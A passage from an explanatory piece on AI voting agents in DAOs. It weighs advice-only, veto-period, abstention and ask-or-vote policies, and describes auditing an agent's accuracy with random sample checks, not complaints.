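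An agent can also only advise, leaving every vote to the member. It can announce its vote and give her time to cancel it, as Kirill's does, or it can abstain when it is unsure. The table shows her average loss under each option when the agent is 80% accurate and asking her counts as a loss of 1. It assumes that she always votes correctly herself, that reading a notice counts as a loss of 0.2, and that she catches 30% of wrong votes before the veto period ends.

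| | L = 10 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always votes | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Advice only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Veto period | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Agent abstains | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent follows the ask-or-vote rule | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Limiting the agent to advice is safe for important votes but wasteful for the rest. It also depends on the member taking part. Someone who ignores most of her ballots now will probably ignore most of the recommendations too, and someone who approves them all unread is in effect letting the agent vote.

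A veto period treats a member's silence as consent. For the important vote, it would be better than asking her only if she caught more than 60% of the agent's mistakes. That seems unlikely if she appointed an agent so that she could stop following votes. A veto period works better as an extra safeguard on votes the agent would have cast without asking.

Abstaining is usually a bad choice on yes-or-no votes. Compared with a right vote, a wrong vote moves the margin by two and an abstention moves it by one, so an abstention counts in the table as half a wrong vote. By that measure, the agent's best guess is never worse than abstaining, because it is right at least half the time. Abstaining makes sense if the member minds being on record for the wrong side much more than missing a vote. If a wrong vote is five times as bad for her as a missed one, the agent should abstain whenever it is less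 than 80% sure. She may also prefer abstention when many members' agents are likely to make the same mistake.

Event Horizon, a live system on Arbitrum that lets people vote through a shared pool of voting power, has moved all its voting to agents. According to *Event Horizon Updates*, a member can still tell her agent exactly how to vote, but the operator can intervene. The operator wanted this power after someone apparently posed as several people to misuse the pool. It would need to publish each intervention, because otherwise a member couldn't tell whether her agent had misjudged her wishes or the operator had overruled it.

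### Checking an agent in use

An agent that passed its tests in January may be unfaithful by June. Its member may have changed her mind, the DAO may be voting on new subjects, or the company that provides the agent's language model may have replaced that model. The member can check by voting on a random sample of proposals herself and comparing her votes with the agent's.

For each proposal, the agent first records the vote it intends to cast. The software then randomly decides whether to include the proposal in the sample. If it does, the member gets the text and votes before seeing the agent's choice. Her vote should be the one that counts, so that she has a reason to read the proposal carefully and is protected if the agent chose wrongly.

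Suppose a DAO holds 100 votes in a year. Under the ask-or-vote rule, the agent asks the member about 10 of them, 6 of which it would have predicted correctly. It is ready to cast the other 90 alone, but the software picks 20 of those at random for the member to check, and the agent matches her on 18. This suggests that about 81 of the 90 predictions are correct, which puts the agent's accuracy for the year at about (6 + 81)/100, or 87%. The votes cast should match her view more often, about 93% of the time, because she casts 30 herself and about 63 of the other 70 should match.

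Using only the 10 votes the agent asked about would have given a match rate of 60%, because the agent asks about the votes it finds hard. Those 10 votes are still useful for testing calibration at low confidence. With only 20 random checks, the 95% interval for 18 matches runs from about 70% to 97%.

A member shouldn't rewrite her agent because of one low score. Over ten checks of 20 votes each, an agent that is 90% accurate has a 36% chance of matching her on 15 or fewer votes at least once. She could respond to a low score by checking another 20 votes and having the agent ask her more often in the meantime. A 90% accurate agent would score 15 or lower on both checks only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 58% for an agent whose accuracy had fallen to 70%.

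If the second score is also low, the agent needs a new profile, but the builder should first look for the cause. Rerunning the agent on old proposals will show whether a new language model has changed its votes. If the votes are the same, the member can answer a few of the old questions again to check whether her views have changed. If they haven't, the problem may be limited to a new kind of proposal, and a short interview on that subject might fix it. The builder can add the answers from the failed checks to the new profile and test it on fresh votes.

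MakerDAO's delegation contracts expire after a year, and a delegate who wants to continue has to attract token holders again. As a simple safeguard, an agent's authority could expire in the same way unless its member renews it after seeing the agent's latest score.

### Why complaints aren't enough

Reviewing only the votes a member complains about would take less work, but it gives a biased estimate of the agreement rate. Suppose an agent casts 100 votes and gets 10 wrong. The member notices and complains about 4 of these. She also complains about one vote that matched her view, because she disliked what happened afterwards. The agent was right on one of the five votes she complained about, an agreement rate of 20%. If the builder also counts every vote without a complaint as right, the rate is 96%. The true rate is 90%, but nobody can work that out from the complaints without knowing how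 many mistakes she missed.

In the surveys that Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki used, about two in five people weren't sure how their representative had voted on a typical bill. People also overestimated how much they agreed with representatives of their own party. On a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), those who had actually disagreed with such a representative on every vote in the survey rated their agreement at −0.06 on average, close to neutral. A member who likes her agent may overestimate their agreement just as much.

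Complaints can also fall without the agent improving. A member who complains about five votes in spring and none in autumn may have stopped reading the agent's notices. If the builder corrects the agent only when she complains, the agent will learn more about the subjects she already watches than about those she left entirely to it.
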